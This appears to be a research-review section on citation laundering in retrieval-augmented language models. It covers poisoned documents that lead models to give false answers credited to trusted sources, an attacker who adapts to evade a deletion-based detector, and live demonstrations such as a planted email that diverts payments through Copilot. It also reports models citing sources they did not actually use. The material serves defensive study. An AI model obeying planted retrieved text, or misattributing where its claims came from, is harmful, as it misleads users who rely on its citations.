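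### Why a model can cite the wrong source

In the most common design, the model writes a citation marker such as "[2]" in the same way as it writes any other token, and software then turns the marker into a link. If the marker follows the claim, the probability of the pair is

$$P(\text{claim}, \text{marker}) = P(\text{claim} \mid q, D) \times P(\text{marker} \mid q, D, \text{claim})$$

where $q$ is the question and $D$ the retrieved documents. The first factor settles what the answer says, and the second settles which document gets the credit. Nothing in the second factor forces the marker to name the document that determined the claim. The model picks a marker that is likely in that context, and the order or labels of the documents can affect which one is likely. Other systems add citations in a later pass over the finished answer, but Guo points out that this doesn't tie the marker to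 the cause of the claim either.

Even without an attack, many sentences in a model's answer have no single source. The model may combine two documents in one sentence or add something from parametric memory, but it still has to attach a citation marker. According to earlier work that Guo cites, citation correctness in long answers is only about 0.1 to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, on tests that use open collections.

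Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured the effect of a label that told the model whether a human or a language model had written each document. They took 500 questions from each of two public collections and used questions for which only one retrieved document contained the answer. They then changed the labels but not the texts. The table gives the average share of citations that pointed to the document with the answer, for Natural Questions, when a human had written that document. The other documents carried the "human" label in the first column of figures and the "AI" label in the last.

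| Model | Answer document labelled "AI" | No labels | Answer document labelled "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.0% | 51.0% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8% | 53.5% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4 | 60.3% | 64.1% | 66.1% |

Swapping the labels moved the figure by 6 to 15 percentage points, always in favour of the document with the human label, while the share of correct answers changed by less than three points. The labels therefore affected which sources the models credited much more than the answers they gave, as one would expect if the two choices are partly independent. The bias also appeared when the researchers put false "AI" labels on documents that were all original.

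In this way, a model might credit a figure from an unsigned planted page to a signed policy, although the experiment did not include false documents. All three models are old, and newer ones may respond differently to such labels.

Guo found that a document's position also affects how often it is cited. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, answered from three documents with no attack, it cited the first in 6% of answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. In another test, Guo swapped the labels on the documents, and the model followed the label 20% of the time and the text that had originally carried it 10% of the time. All the rates in that test are multiples of 10%, so they may come from as few as ten questions.

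### Attacking the answer and the citation together

Guo's main experiment tested whether one poisoned document could make the model give a wrong answer and credit that answer to a chosen, trusted source. This test adds a third condition to the retrieval and generation conditions of Zou and colleagues, which is that the model must cite a particular document that contains no evidence for the false answer. Guo calls this outcome citation laundering.

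Each question came with three documents. Two were genuine, with at least one supporting the correct answer, and the third was replaced by the poisoned document. One question asks which actor appeared in several films. The correct answer is Ryan Phillippe, but the attack is meant to make the model answer Colin Farrell and credit that answer to a genuine page that a careful reader would consult.

Guo tested six open models on 100 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and MultiModalQA, the second of which has questions that combine text and tables. The table gives the MultiModalQA results, with models ordered by how often they cited the trusted source before the attack. The middle three columns of figures cover an attack whose poisoned document contained no instructions. The last column covers an attack whose document included explicit instructions on what to answer and what to cite.

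| Model | Cited the trusted source, no attack | Wrong answer | Cited the trusted source | Both | Both, with explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 25% | 13% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 69% | 64% | 84% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 33% | 27% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 18% | 9% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 33% | 30% | 32% |

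Guo ran most of the further tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the reference model. The poisoned text raised the share of questions on which it gave the attacker's answer from 1% to 68%, even though the correct evidence was still in its input. When shuffled words replaced the poisoned text, the rate stayed at 1%, so the content of the document caused the errors. Only 13% of the answers were both wrong and credited to the trusted source. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 8% to 21%.

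Misleading the model was thus much easier than controlling the citation. The reference model cited the trusted source in 25% of its answers before the attack and in 25% during it. If wrong answers and citations of that source had been unrelated, they would have coincided in about

$$0.68 \times 0.25 = 0.17$$

or 17% of answers, slightly more than the 13% that Guo observed. On three of the other models, the attack made citations of the trusted source less common. Many of the false attributions may therefore come from ordinary citing habits that persist when the answer changes.

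Gemma-4-E4B is the clear exception. It cited the trusted source almost twice as often under the attack without instructions, and the joint rate reached 64%. With an explicit instruction, the rate was 84%, the highest in the study, and some answers repeated the instruction word for word. This model readily follows instructions in retrieved text, but filtering out commands would not solve the problem, because the joint rate was 64% even without them.

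Position also affected the joint rate. For the attack with an explicit instruction, moving the trusted source from first to second place raised the reference model's joint rate from 3% to 13%. The citing habit probably explains most of this increase but not all of it, because the poisoned document also moved, which raised the rate of wrong answers from 20% to 29%.

On HotpotQA, the attack without instructions had a joint rate (the share of answers both wrong and credited to the trusted source) between 0% and 49%. Unlike most of the MultiModalQA figures, these need correcting for a baseline, because 1% to 13% of HotpotQA answers were scored this way even without an attack. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 13% before the attack and 19% during it, so the attack added only about six points.

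### Do models that cite more run a greater risk?

Guo concludes that models that tend to cite more are more vulnerable, and that the models most useful for answers people can check are the most exposed. Part of this is certain, because Qwen2-VL-2B almost never wrote a citation in the standard format and so could hardly write a false one, even though it gave the attacker's answer to about half the questions.

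Among the five models that do cite, the pattern is weak. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source most often before the attack, but their joint rates under the attack without instructions were only 30% and 9%, compared with Gemma's 64%. Gemma's citation rate before the attack was in the middle of the group, so an operator could not have used it to identify Gemma as the most vulnerable model. Guo describes Gemma as the most citation-prone model, but this is true only under attack.

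The developer's instructions to the model may also matter. When Guo asked the reference model to cite a source for every claim and to report conflicts between sources, the joint rate for the attack with an explicit instruction rose from 13% to 29%. Some of this increase could come from the scoring method, which counts any response that contains the false answer and cites the trusted source, even if the model presents the two as conflicting. Guo read 22 of the responses flagged in the study and found that each asserted the false answer and credited it to the trusted source, but doesn't say how many came from this test.

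### When the poisoned document was the actual cause

A wrong answer with a false citation could have some cause other than the poisoned document. Guo therefore used source deletion to measure how much each document influenced the answer. For a set of documents $S$, the influence of document $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid q, S)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid q, S \setminus \{S_i\})\big)$$

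where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities for the words of the answer shift when document $i$ is missing. The calculation ignores the citation markers. If $\Delta_i$ is near zero, the model would have written much the same answer without that document.

The poisoned document had the most influence in 5 of the 13 cases on the reference model, which gives the stricter rate of 5%. The trusted source had the most influence in another 7. With an explicit instruction, the poisoned document had the most influence in 8 of 13 cases.

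Guo treats the stricter rate as the primary result and calls the citation honest in the 7 cases where the trusted source had the most influence. That suits a study of what caused the answer, but it is too lenient for judging whether readers are misled, because the trusted source contains no evidence for the false answer, whatever its influence on the wording. To an employee who reads "30 days" with a link to a policy that says 60, the attribution is false in all 13 cases. The 5% figure is more useful for judging whether source deletion could trace such an answer to the poisoned document.

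The paper also reports that the poisoned document was the main influence in every case measured. That result comes from a different test, which covered up to 20 wrong answers for each of several simpler attacks, regardless of which sources the answers cited. The test measured how much each document raised the probability of the false answer, and the poisoned document naturally raises it most. The stricter rate probably uses the formula above, which covers the whole wording of the answer, so a trusted source can score highly by influencing the words around the false name.

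Guo fixed the three documents for each question in advance, so the main results don't measure how hard it is to get a poisoned document retrieved. In a separate test on about 500 documents, the poisoned ones reached the top five for 97% of questions. That is a tiny collection, but the PoisonedRAG results suggest that poisoned documents can also be retrieved from much larger ones. The more serious limit is that all six models tested are small, and no experiment of this kind covers the large commercial models that most people use.

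### Do citations make readers believe an answer?

A false citation does extra damage only if it makes readers more willing to believe the claim. Li and Aral tested this in 2024 with 4,927 US adults, who rated Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants saw the answers with reference links and others saw the same text without them. The links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a small but statistically significant effect.

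For seven of the questions, the researchers also made versions in which one link was wrong. Trust didn't measurably fall, and they conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid. The evidence for this is better for broken links than for links to irrelevant pages:

| Wrong link | Questions | Change in trust | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 5 | −0.02 | −0.05 to +0.01 |
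| Leads to an irrelevant page | 2 | −0.01 | −0.14 to +0.12 |

A loss of 0.09 points would cancel the benefit of having links. The data rule out a loss that large for broken links but not for irrelevant links, which are closer to false attribution. The other links in each answer also stayed valid, so a participant who checked one of those would have found nothing wrong.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask ten questions of their own and rate GPT-4's answers for trust from 1 to 10. Each answer came with no citation, one or five. The citations were either relevant web pages or random ones that belonged to other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant ones raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

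Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%), and 42% of the participants who were shown citations checked at least once. Answers with a random citation that someone had checked were rated 7.55 on average, against 7.73 for answers with no citation. The difference is not statistically significant, so a random citation seems to lose its benefit once a reader checks it. Some of those readers may have already distrusted the answer, which would explain both the check and the low rating.

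Readers can spot a random citation from its web address alone, because the address shows that the page is about another subject. They could not spot the kind of citation in Guo's experiment this way. The finance policy is a plausible source for an expenses deadline, and readers would have to check the relevant line to learn that the deadline given there is 60 days. Neither study of trust tested a relevant, reputable source that fails to support the claim. Such a citation would probably earn at least as much trust as a random one, but this is an inference.

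Other experiments found that citations can protect readers from false claims. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants judged claims from a data-analysis chatbot. Compared with no explanation, citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

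These results are compatible with the studies of trust if the effect depends on whether readers see the evidence. The data chatbot showed the steps and results of its analysis in a window beside the claim, so participants could compare them. Ding and colleagues showed a number and, at most, an address. A citation to the finance policy would help the employee more if the assistant also showed the sentence that gives the deadline, provided that software copied that sentence from the policy instead of the model writing it.

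### How often readers open the links

Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that people who saw an AI summary in Google's results clicked on its sources only about 1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without.

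Pew's comparison can't establish that the summaries caused the drop, because the searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested for a causal effect with an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited over 1,000 people to install a browser extension that removed the summaries for a random part of the group. They report in ProMarket that a summary cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches with no click at all by 34.5%. The results are preliminary, but they indicate that many people stop at the summary when they would otherwise have opened a page.

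It is often reasonable not to open a link. A wrong answer about an actor's age does little harm, and the studies don't separate such searches from important ones. They also don't cover workplace assistants, and an employee with a large claim to file may check more carefully than a person using Google.

Still, a firm can't count on its readers to find a false attribution. Suppose 50 employees receive the "30 days" reply with a link to the finance policy, and each independently has a 1% chance of opening it. The probability that nobody does is

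$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

or 61%. At a 10% chance, which is the rate at which Ding's participants looked at citations, it falls to about 0.5%. One of the 50 would then almost certainly open the policy, but that person would still have to find the right line and report the error before it helped anyone else.

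## How can a false attribution be detected?

Few readers open citations, so an operator who wants to stop false attributions has to check each citation before sending the answer. This means checking both whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the model got the claim from that source.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the source also had a causal effect on the claim. When asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer "Berlin" from parametric memory and then cite a retrieved document that supports the answer. That citation is correct but not faithful, and a reader can't distinguish it from a faithful one.

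The table shows how both questions apply to the reply "30 days". In this example, the firm once had a 30-day deadline, and an old staff handout still lists it.

| Cited source | Where the model got "30 days" | Supports the claim? | Caused the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page | Planted page | Yes | Yes |
| Old handout | Planted page | Yes | No |
| Finance policy | A rule on hotel refunds in the policy, which the model misread | No | Yes |
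| Finance policy | Planted page | No | No |

The two citations of the finance policy are most harmful to an employee who only wants the deadline, because the deadline in the policy is 60 days. Someone looking for the planted page also needs to know about the citation of the handout, because that citation hides where the answer came from.

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for answering first and finding a source afterwards. They tested for it in Command R+, a model Cohere trained for RAG. They took a short phrase the model had cited, added it to a different document that gave no evidence for the claim, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if they picked that document at random, and 55% to 57% of the time if it was already relevant to the question.

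Matching words can therefore lead a model to cite a document. The researchers designed the documents to provoke post-rationalisation, so the higher figures don't show its normal rate. A phrase alone doesn't support a claim, so a good check for support should catch many of these citations.

### How a support check works

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard test, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A person reads the source and decides whether they would accept the sentence "According to the source, [claim]." The source can support a claim without stating it word for word. For example, it supports the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out if it gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968.

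AIS leaves the quality of the source to other checks, so a false claim can pass by citing a planted page.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the test in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, which introduced a benchmark called ALCE. They used an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another. Let $\phi(C, s) = 1$ if the sources in $C$, read together, imply the statement $s$, and 0 otherwise. A statement has support if $\phi(C, s) = 1$ for the set $C$ of all the sources it cites. One of those sources, $c$, is irrelevant if

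$$\phi(\{c\}, s) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

The test for irrelevant sources matters when an answer cites a bad source beside a trusted one. Suppose the "30 days" reply cites both the planted page and the finance policy. An operator who checks only the combined sources may accept the statement, because the planted page contains the 30-day deadline, and would miss that the policy doesn't support it. The test marks the policy as irrelevant because the planted page supports the statement on its own and the policy doesn't.

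ALCE's judgements matched human judgements about 85% of the time on whether a statement had support and 78% of the time on whether a citation was relevant. ALCE has no category for a source that supports only part of a statement.

### The support check against false attributions

Guo tested a strict support check on the citation attacks, using a separate language model to check each claim against its cited source. The table shows the results for the reference model on 100 questions.

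| Poisoned document | Answers with citations | Rejected | False attributions | False attributions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 29 | 0 | – |
| One false sentence | 44 | 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Explicit instruction | 47 | 31 | 13 | 1 |
| Natural prose, no instruction | 46 | 37 | 13 | 2 |

The check rejected 27 of the 31 false attributions. It also rejected 29 of the 49 cited answers (59%) that the model gave without an attack, which Guo considers too many for the check to be usable. Guo counts every citation in the run without an attack as legitimate, but some of those rejections may have been right, because the model answered only 46% of the questions correctly in that run and a wrong answer often has no support in its source.

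Many of the errors involved sentences that only name a source, such as "This information comes from source 2", and contain no fact to judge. Guo warns that exempting such sentences from checks would let attackers use them for false attributions. It may be better to check each one together with the claim before it.

An accurate support check would reject a false attribution because, by Guo's own definition, the trusted source contains no evidence for the false answer. An employee who opened the finance policy would likewise find 60 days instead of 30. Guo also argues that support checks fail in principle because they examine only the cited source, while the false claim came from a different document, so they can't show what caused the answer. They indeed can't identify the planted page or distinguish an attack from an ordinary mistake, but the operator can detect the false attribution and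 withhold the answer without knowing either.

A perfectly accurate support check would miss a false attribution only when the cited source agrees with a claim that came from somewhere else, as the old handout does. In Guo's experiment, the difficulty was the accuracy of the check.

### How accurate support checks are now

Newer models check citations better, but they still reject many good ones. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many of which they had altered to be wrong. In one pair, the claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited textbook page described it as infinite.

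The models rejected about 86% of the most subtly altered claims, such as those crediting the wrong person, and nearly all of the negated ones. They also wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that supported their claims. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy. All the claims and citations came from one artificial report, so the error rates may differ on a firm's own documents.

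Even the lowest of these error rates produces many false alarms when false attributions are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 citations are false, and a check catches 90% of them and wrongly rejects 18% of the rest. It raises

$$90 + 0.18 \times 9{,}900 = 1{,}872$$

alarms, of which about 5% are real. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the assistant show the relevant passage beside the claim. It would be too many if each alarm blocked an answer.

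A checker may also mistake a source on the right topic for one that supports the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that, for legal citations, giving the checker the cited page raised recall but also raised the false positive rate by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points. It suggests finding the relevant part of the source before judging whether that part supports the claim. This should help with the finance policy, which is entirely about expenses and differs from the false claim by one number.

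### Measuring which source caused the claim

Source deletion addresses the cause directly, by measuring the influence $\Delta_i$ of each document $i$ on the words of the answer. If the answer cites document $b$, Guo defines the causal citation gap as

$$\max_i \Delta_i - \Delta_b$$

The gap is zero when the cited source had the most influence and positive when another document had more.

A related measure looks only at the false answer $a^*$ and asks how far its log-likelihood falls without document $i$:

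$$\log p(a^* \mid q, S) - \log p(a^* \mid q, S \setminus \{S_i\})$$

where $q$ is the question and $S$ the set of retrieved documents. For the attack with an explicit instruction, the average fall was 4.55 without the poisoned document and 0.13 without the trusted source. Since $e^{4.55} \approx 95$ and $e^{0.13} \approx 1.14$, removing the poisoned document made the false answer about 95 times less likely, while removing the trusted source hardly changed it.

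Suppose the same numbers applied to the expenses assistant, and it gave "30 days" with a probability of 90%. Removing the planted page would lower that probability to about 1%, while removing the finance policy would lower it to about 79%. The gap on this measure would be $4.55 - 0.13 = 4.42$, so the planted page would be the source of the claim even though the reply cited the policy.

Guo's detector uses the first measure, which covers the whole wording of the answer. It flags an answer when the gap exceeds a threshold, set so that at most about 5% of answers would be flagged without an attack. On the reference model, the threshold was zero. After flagging an answer, the system removes the most influential document and answers the question again.

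| Poisoned document | False attributions caught | False alarms | False attribution rate before the defence | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false sentence | 33% | 11% | 6% | 4% |
| Explicit instruction | 77% | 6% | 13% | 3% |
| Natural prose, no instruction | 46% | 15% | 13% | 7% |

The correct answer came back in roughly 40% of the flagged cases. But the detection rates are based on only 13 cases each. The 77% is 10 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 92%, and the 46% is 6 cases, with an interval of about 23% to 71%. The false alarm rates appear to be shares of all answers with citations, including the false attributions. With those excluded, the rates would be nearer 9% for the explicit instruction and 21% for natural prose.

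False attribution is harder to detect in natural prose because the trusted source often influences the wording around the false fact. Scoring only the false fact should reduce this problem, and Guo suggests an influence measure of this kind for future work. An operator can score any claim in the answer the same way. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) describes a method that needs little compute because the model doesn't write new answers. The method removes each document in turn and recalculates the likelihood of the finished answer. Each document keeps its label, so renumbered citations don't distort the result.

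### Where source deletion fails

The detector worked badly on the models that cite most readily, which often cited a source other than the most influential one even without an attack. Letting 95% of clean answers through required a threshold of 14.7 for Phi-4-mini and 101.8 for Qwen3-4B, and at those levels the detector caught nothing. With the threshold at zero, false alarms rose to between 28% and 45%. Guo concludes that the defence is least useful on the models where it is most needed.

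Some of those large gaps may come from correct citations. Many of the test questions need facts from two documents, and a model can correctly cite one of them for part of the answer while the other has more influence on the answer as a whole. Measuring the gap separately for each claim would avoid this confusion.

Guo also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. The planted document quoted the trusted source, so that the trusted source did influence the answer. This raised false attributions from 13% of answers under the ordinary attack to 21%. The defence reduced these figures to 7% and 12%. The detector caught nearly the same share of false attributions as before (43% instead of 46%), so the attacker gained mainly by producing more of them.

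A faster version of the detector, which first checks the two documents that share the most words with the answer, caught 46% of the false attributions caused by explicit instructions and 38% of those caused by natural prose.

### Source deletion without the model's probabilities

Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities that these formulas need. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, compare the written answers instead. If $A$ and $A_{-i}$ are the sets of words in the answers with and without document $i$, the change in the answer is

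$$1 - \frac{|A \cap A_{-i}|}{|A \cup A_{-i}|}$$

The overall score combines this one with a similar score for the citations, at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the model chooses its words almost deterministically, a changed answer is evidence that the document mattered, but an unchanged answer proves little because the probabilities may have moved without changing the most likely words.

Counting shared words is a crude way to measure a change in facts. If "Staff have 30 days" becomes "Staff have 60 days", the two answers share three of five distinct words, so the measured change is 0.4. If the original answer instead becomes "The deadline is 30 days", the two share two of seven, so the measured change is 0.71, although the deadline is the same. An operator should compare the claims in the two answers and give less weight to the wording.

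Faizan and Alharthi report an example in which the citations passed an audit while seven uncited documents had affected the answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems because their threshold for influence is normally the median score of the retrieved documents, so about half the documents count as influential whatever the model did. They also left deletion out of their main run of 7,405 questions because each question would have needed about 11 runs.

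Ordinary randomness can also change an answer, so *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the effect of removing a news article with the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. Of 460 removals that clearly moved a model's forecast, 107 (23%) left its written reasoning unchanged, so reading the model's explanation is a poor substitute for deleting the document and checking whether the answer changes.

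### Changing a fact instead of removing a document

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a different approach in *Cited but Unused*. They left every document in place and changed one fact:

1. Find a number that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false number everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.

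The model took the number from the passages if the new answer contains the false number, and from parametric memory if it repeats the original one. For the expenses assistant, an operator could change every "60 days" to "45 days" in a test copy of the documents. A reply of "60 days" would show that the model had not taken the figure from those documents.

The table gives the results for 800 questions answered from Wikipedia, with no attacker involved.

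| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited sources for nearly all claims they took from memory, about as often as they did for claims from the passages. Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, one model answered 1037 and cited two passages, although the altered text gave 1866.

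The rates depend on how implausible the false number is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the lower figure is probably closer to the normal rate. Small slips in the method also affect the rates. When Abbas and colleagues changed only the body of each passage, the rate for the same model was 18.7% instead of 8.2%, largely because the original number still appeared in a title.

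The problem should be rarer for private facts, where the greater danger is that the model treats whatever the documents contain as true. One mildly encouraging result is that, in about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer repeated the false number but also included the true one and a warning that the source seemed wrong. Smaller models almost never did this.

Changing facts might also help when two documents agree, a case where removing one document at a time fails. An operator could write "31 days" in the planted page and "32 days" in the old handout, then see which number the assistant repeats. Abbas and colleagues did not test this variant.

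### Why the support check did no better than chance

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could detect which claims came from memory rather than the passages. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random one from the passages. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An entailment-based support check scored between 0.45 and 0.55, and three other entailment models did little better.

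Their explanation doesn't account for their result. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with it, so the source supports the claim. But they had replaced the number in every passage, so the cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B took from memory, compared with 96.5% of the claims it took from the passages. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Their argument is convincing for ordinary use, where the source can agree with the model's memory and a support check then can't, even in principle, detect the false attribution.

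The entailment models failed because they missed a contradiction in the text they were given. They probably classified a passage on the same subject as support, an error that *Is this Citation on Point?* also describes. The language models that Leung and colleagues tested would probably have detected most of these contradictions, since they rejected most claims with altered dates and numbers.

### Why the other detectors are not ready for use

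The table gives the average scores across the six models.

| What the method compares | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities with and without the documents, at the disputed number | 0.79 |
| The same, over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Probabilities with and without particular passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| The claim with the passages (entailment) | 0.51 |
| The strength of memory with that of the retrieved evidence (TrustMargin) | 0.46 |

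Source deletion, which belongs in the third row, was only a little better than chance. ContextCite, a published method that removes many random combinations of passages, scored 0.51 on the one model Abbas and colleagues ran it on. They think deletion measures how much a passage adds to a claim's likelihood, which can be small even for the true source if other passages or the model's memory support the same claim. Their test was whether a claim came from memory, so it doesn't directly measure how well deletion separates a planted page from a trusted one.

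The best method compares the model's confidence in a number with and without the documents. It has four weaknesses:

- It has to know which number to examine. When it had to search the whole answer of Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.67.
- It needs the model's probabilities, which the companies behind the leading commercial models often don't provide.
- It measures what the model knows more than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the numbers without any documents, but for 191 of them it followed the altered passages anyway.
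- It raises too many false alarms, because claims from memory are fairly rare.

Let $c$ be the cost of missing a claim from memory, relative to the cost of one false alarm. Flagging claims is worthwhile only if the share of flags that are right exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half of the flagged attributions are false, and the best result was 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, the share needed falls to one quarter. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by 7% or less for every other model. An operator who wants to measure the problem would do better to change facts in a sample of questions, which requires one extra answer per claim. This works best for short factual answers, about 70% of which contained a suitable number, compared with about 17% of long explanations.

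### Links, quotations and authorship records

Some simpler checks are already practical, though limited. Following each link exposes dead pages and many invented sources, but Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found in *Cited but Not Verified* that it reveals little about whether a page supports the claim that cites it. They had 14 models write research reports from the web and then tested the citations. The table shows four of the models.

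| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The figures in the last column are probably too low, because a language model judged whether the citations supported the claims, and such judges often reject good citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a separate study of biomedical questions, found a smaller problem of the same kind. Nearly all the cited papers existed, but two model judges that read only titles and abstracts judged that 11% to 16% of them did not support the claim.

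Comparing words can also miss a false attribution. *CiteGuard-RAG* (Barua, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every sentence before the user receives the answer. The citation must point to a retrieved passage, and the sentence must either share at least 10% of its words with that passage or have a similar enough vector. Suppose the finance policy reads "Staff have 60 days to claim travel expenses" and the assistant changes 60 to 30. Seven of the eight words match, so the false attribution passes easily. Barua and colleagues chose low thresholds to let accurate paraphrases through. An operator could catch this error by also requiring every number and name in the claim to appear in the cited passage.

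Matching quotations is a stricter check. The operator requires the assistant to quote the sentence it relies on, and software searches for it in the cited document. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) used this method to check every quotation its tools reported. The finance policy contains no sentence that gives staff 30 days to claim travel expenses, so the assistant would have to invent one, and the search would fail. However, if the policy gives 30 days for hotel refunds, the assistant could quote that rule accurately and still be wrong about travel expenses. A person or another model must therefore judge whether the quotation supports the claim.

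Checking a citation's listed authors against publication records can also reveal a false attribution. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats a real paper with the wrong year as a minor mistake, but counts a real title with another work's authors as a fabricated citation, because no such work exists. Its automated verification agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, so the paper added a language model with web search to review the doubtful cases.

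A firm has an easier task, because its file system usually records who created each document. Checking those records would have caught the Copilot answer that attributed Eve's report to Alice. The records would also help with a planted page that falsely credits the 30-day deadline to the finance director. A citation of that page passes both a support check and source deletion, because the page supports the claim and caused the model to make it. The operator can expose the error only by looking for the deadline in something the director wrote or by asking the director.

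## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Planted text has repeatedly misled live products, both in demonstrations and in real campaigns. Most recorded cases involve false information, and several of these also involve false source attribution. None of the recorded cases is a confirmed case of content suppression.

Outsiders can't see everything a commercial assistant read before it answered, so the table applies the definition of misinformation generation to single claims instead of whole answers. The last column shows whether the false text reached the answer through retrieval or another way, such as training.

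| Type | Case | Suppression | Misinformation | False attribution | Through retrieval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | False bank details emailed to a Copilot user | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstration | Invented hot-dog-eating title | No | Yes | Unknown | Almost certainly |
| Demonstration | Invented deodorant brand | Possibly | Yes | Unknown | Probably |
| Campaign | Stories from the Pravda network | Not measured | Yes | Not measured | In part |
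| Campaign | Video posing as a magazine's report | Not measured | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Campaign | False customer-service numbers | Not measured | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Campaign | Buttons that tell an assistant to trust a company | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | No, through saved memory |
| Mixed | Fake and defunct online shops | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| No attacker | Unsupported claims in Google's summaries | Not measured | Not measured | Sometimes | Not tested |

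### Demonstrations on live products

In August 2024 Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity and a former Microsoft security architect, showed how a stranger could use Microsoft 365 Copilot to divert a company's payments. *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes the method. The attacker sends an employee an email that presents the attacker's bank details as those of a firm the employee trusts. When the employee later asks Copilot for that firm's bank details, Copilot can find the email and give the attacker's account.

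The account details are false and Copilot credits them to the wrong party, so two of the three harms occur together. Retrieval must be the cause, because the details exist only in the email. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can add text to this corpus, whereas the attacker in the ConfusedPilot experiment was a colleague with access to a shared drive. Copilot may also have suppressed the firm's genuine details, but Lazzaro doesn't say whether the mailbox contained them. She describes the demonstration as a proof of concept, not as evidence that criminals were using the method.

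In the best-known demonstration on the open web, which needed even less access, BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website claiming that he was a champion hot-dog eater. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by the next day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the claim. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

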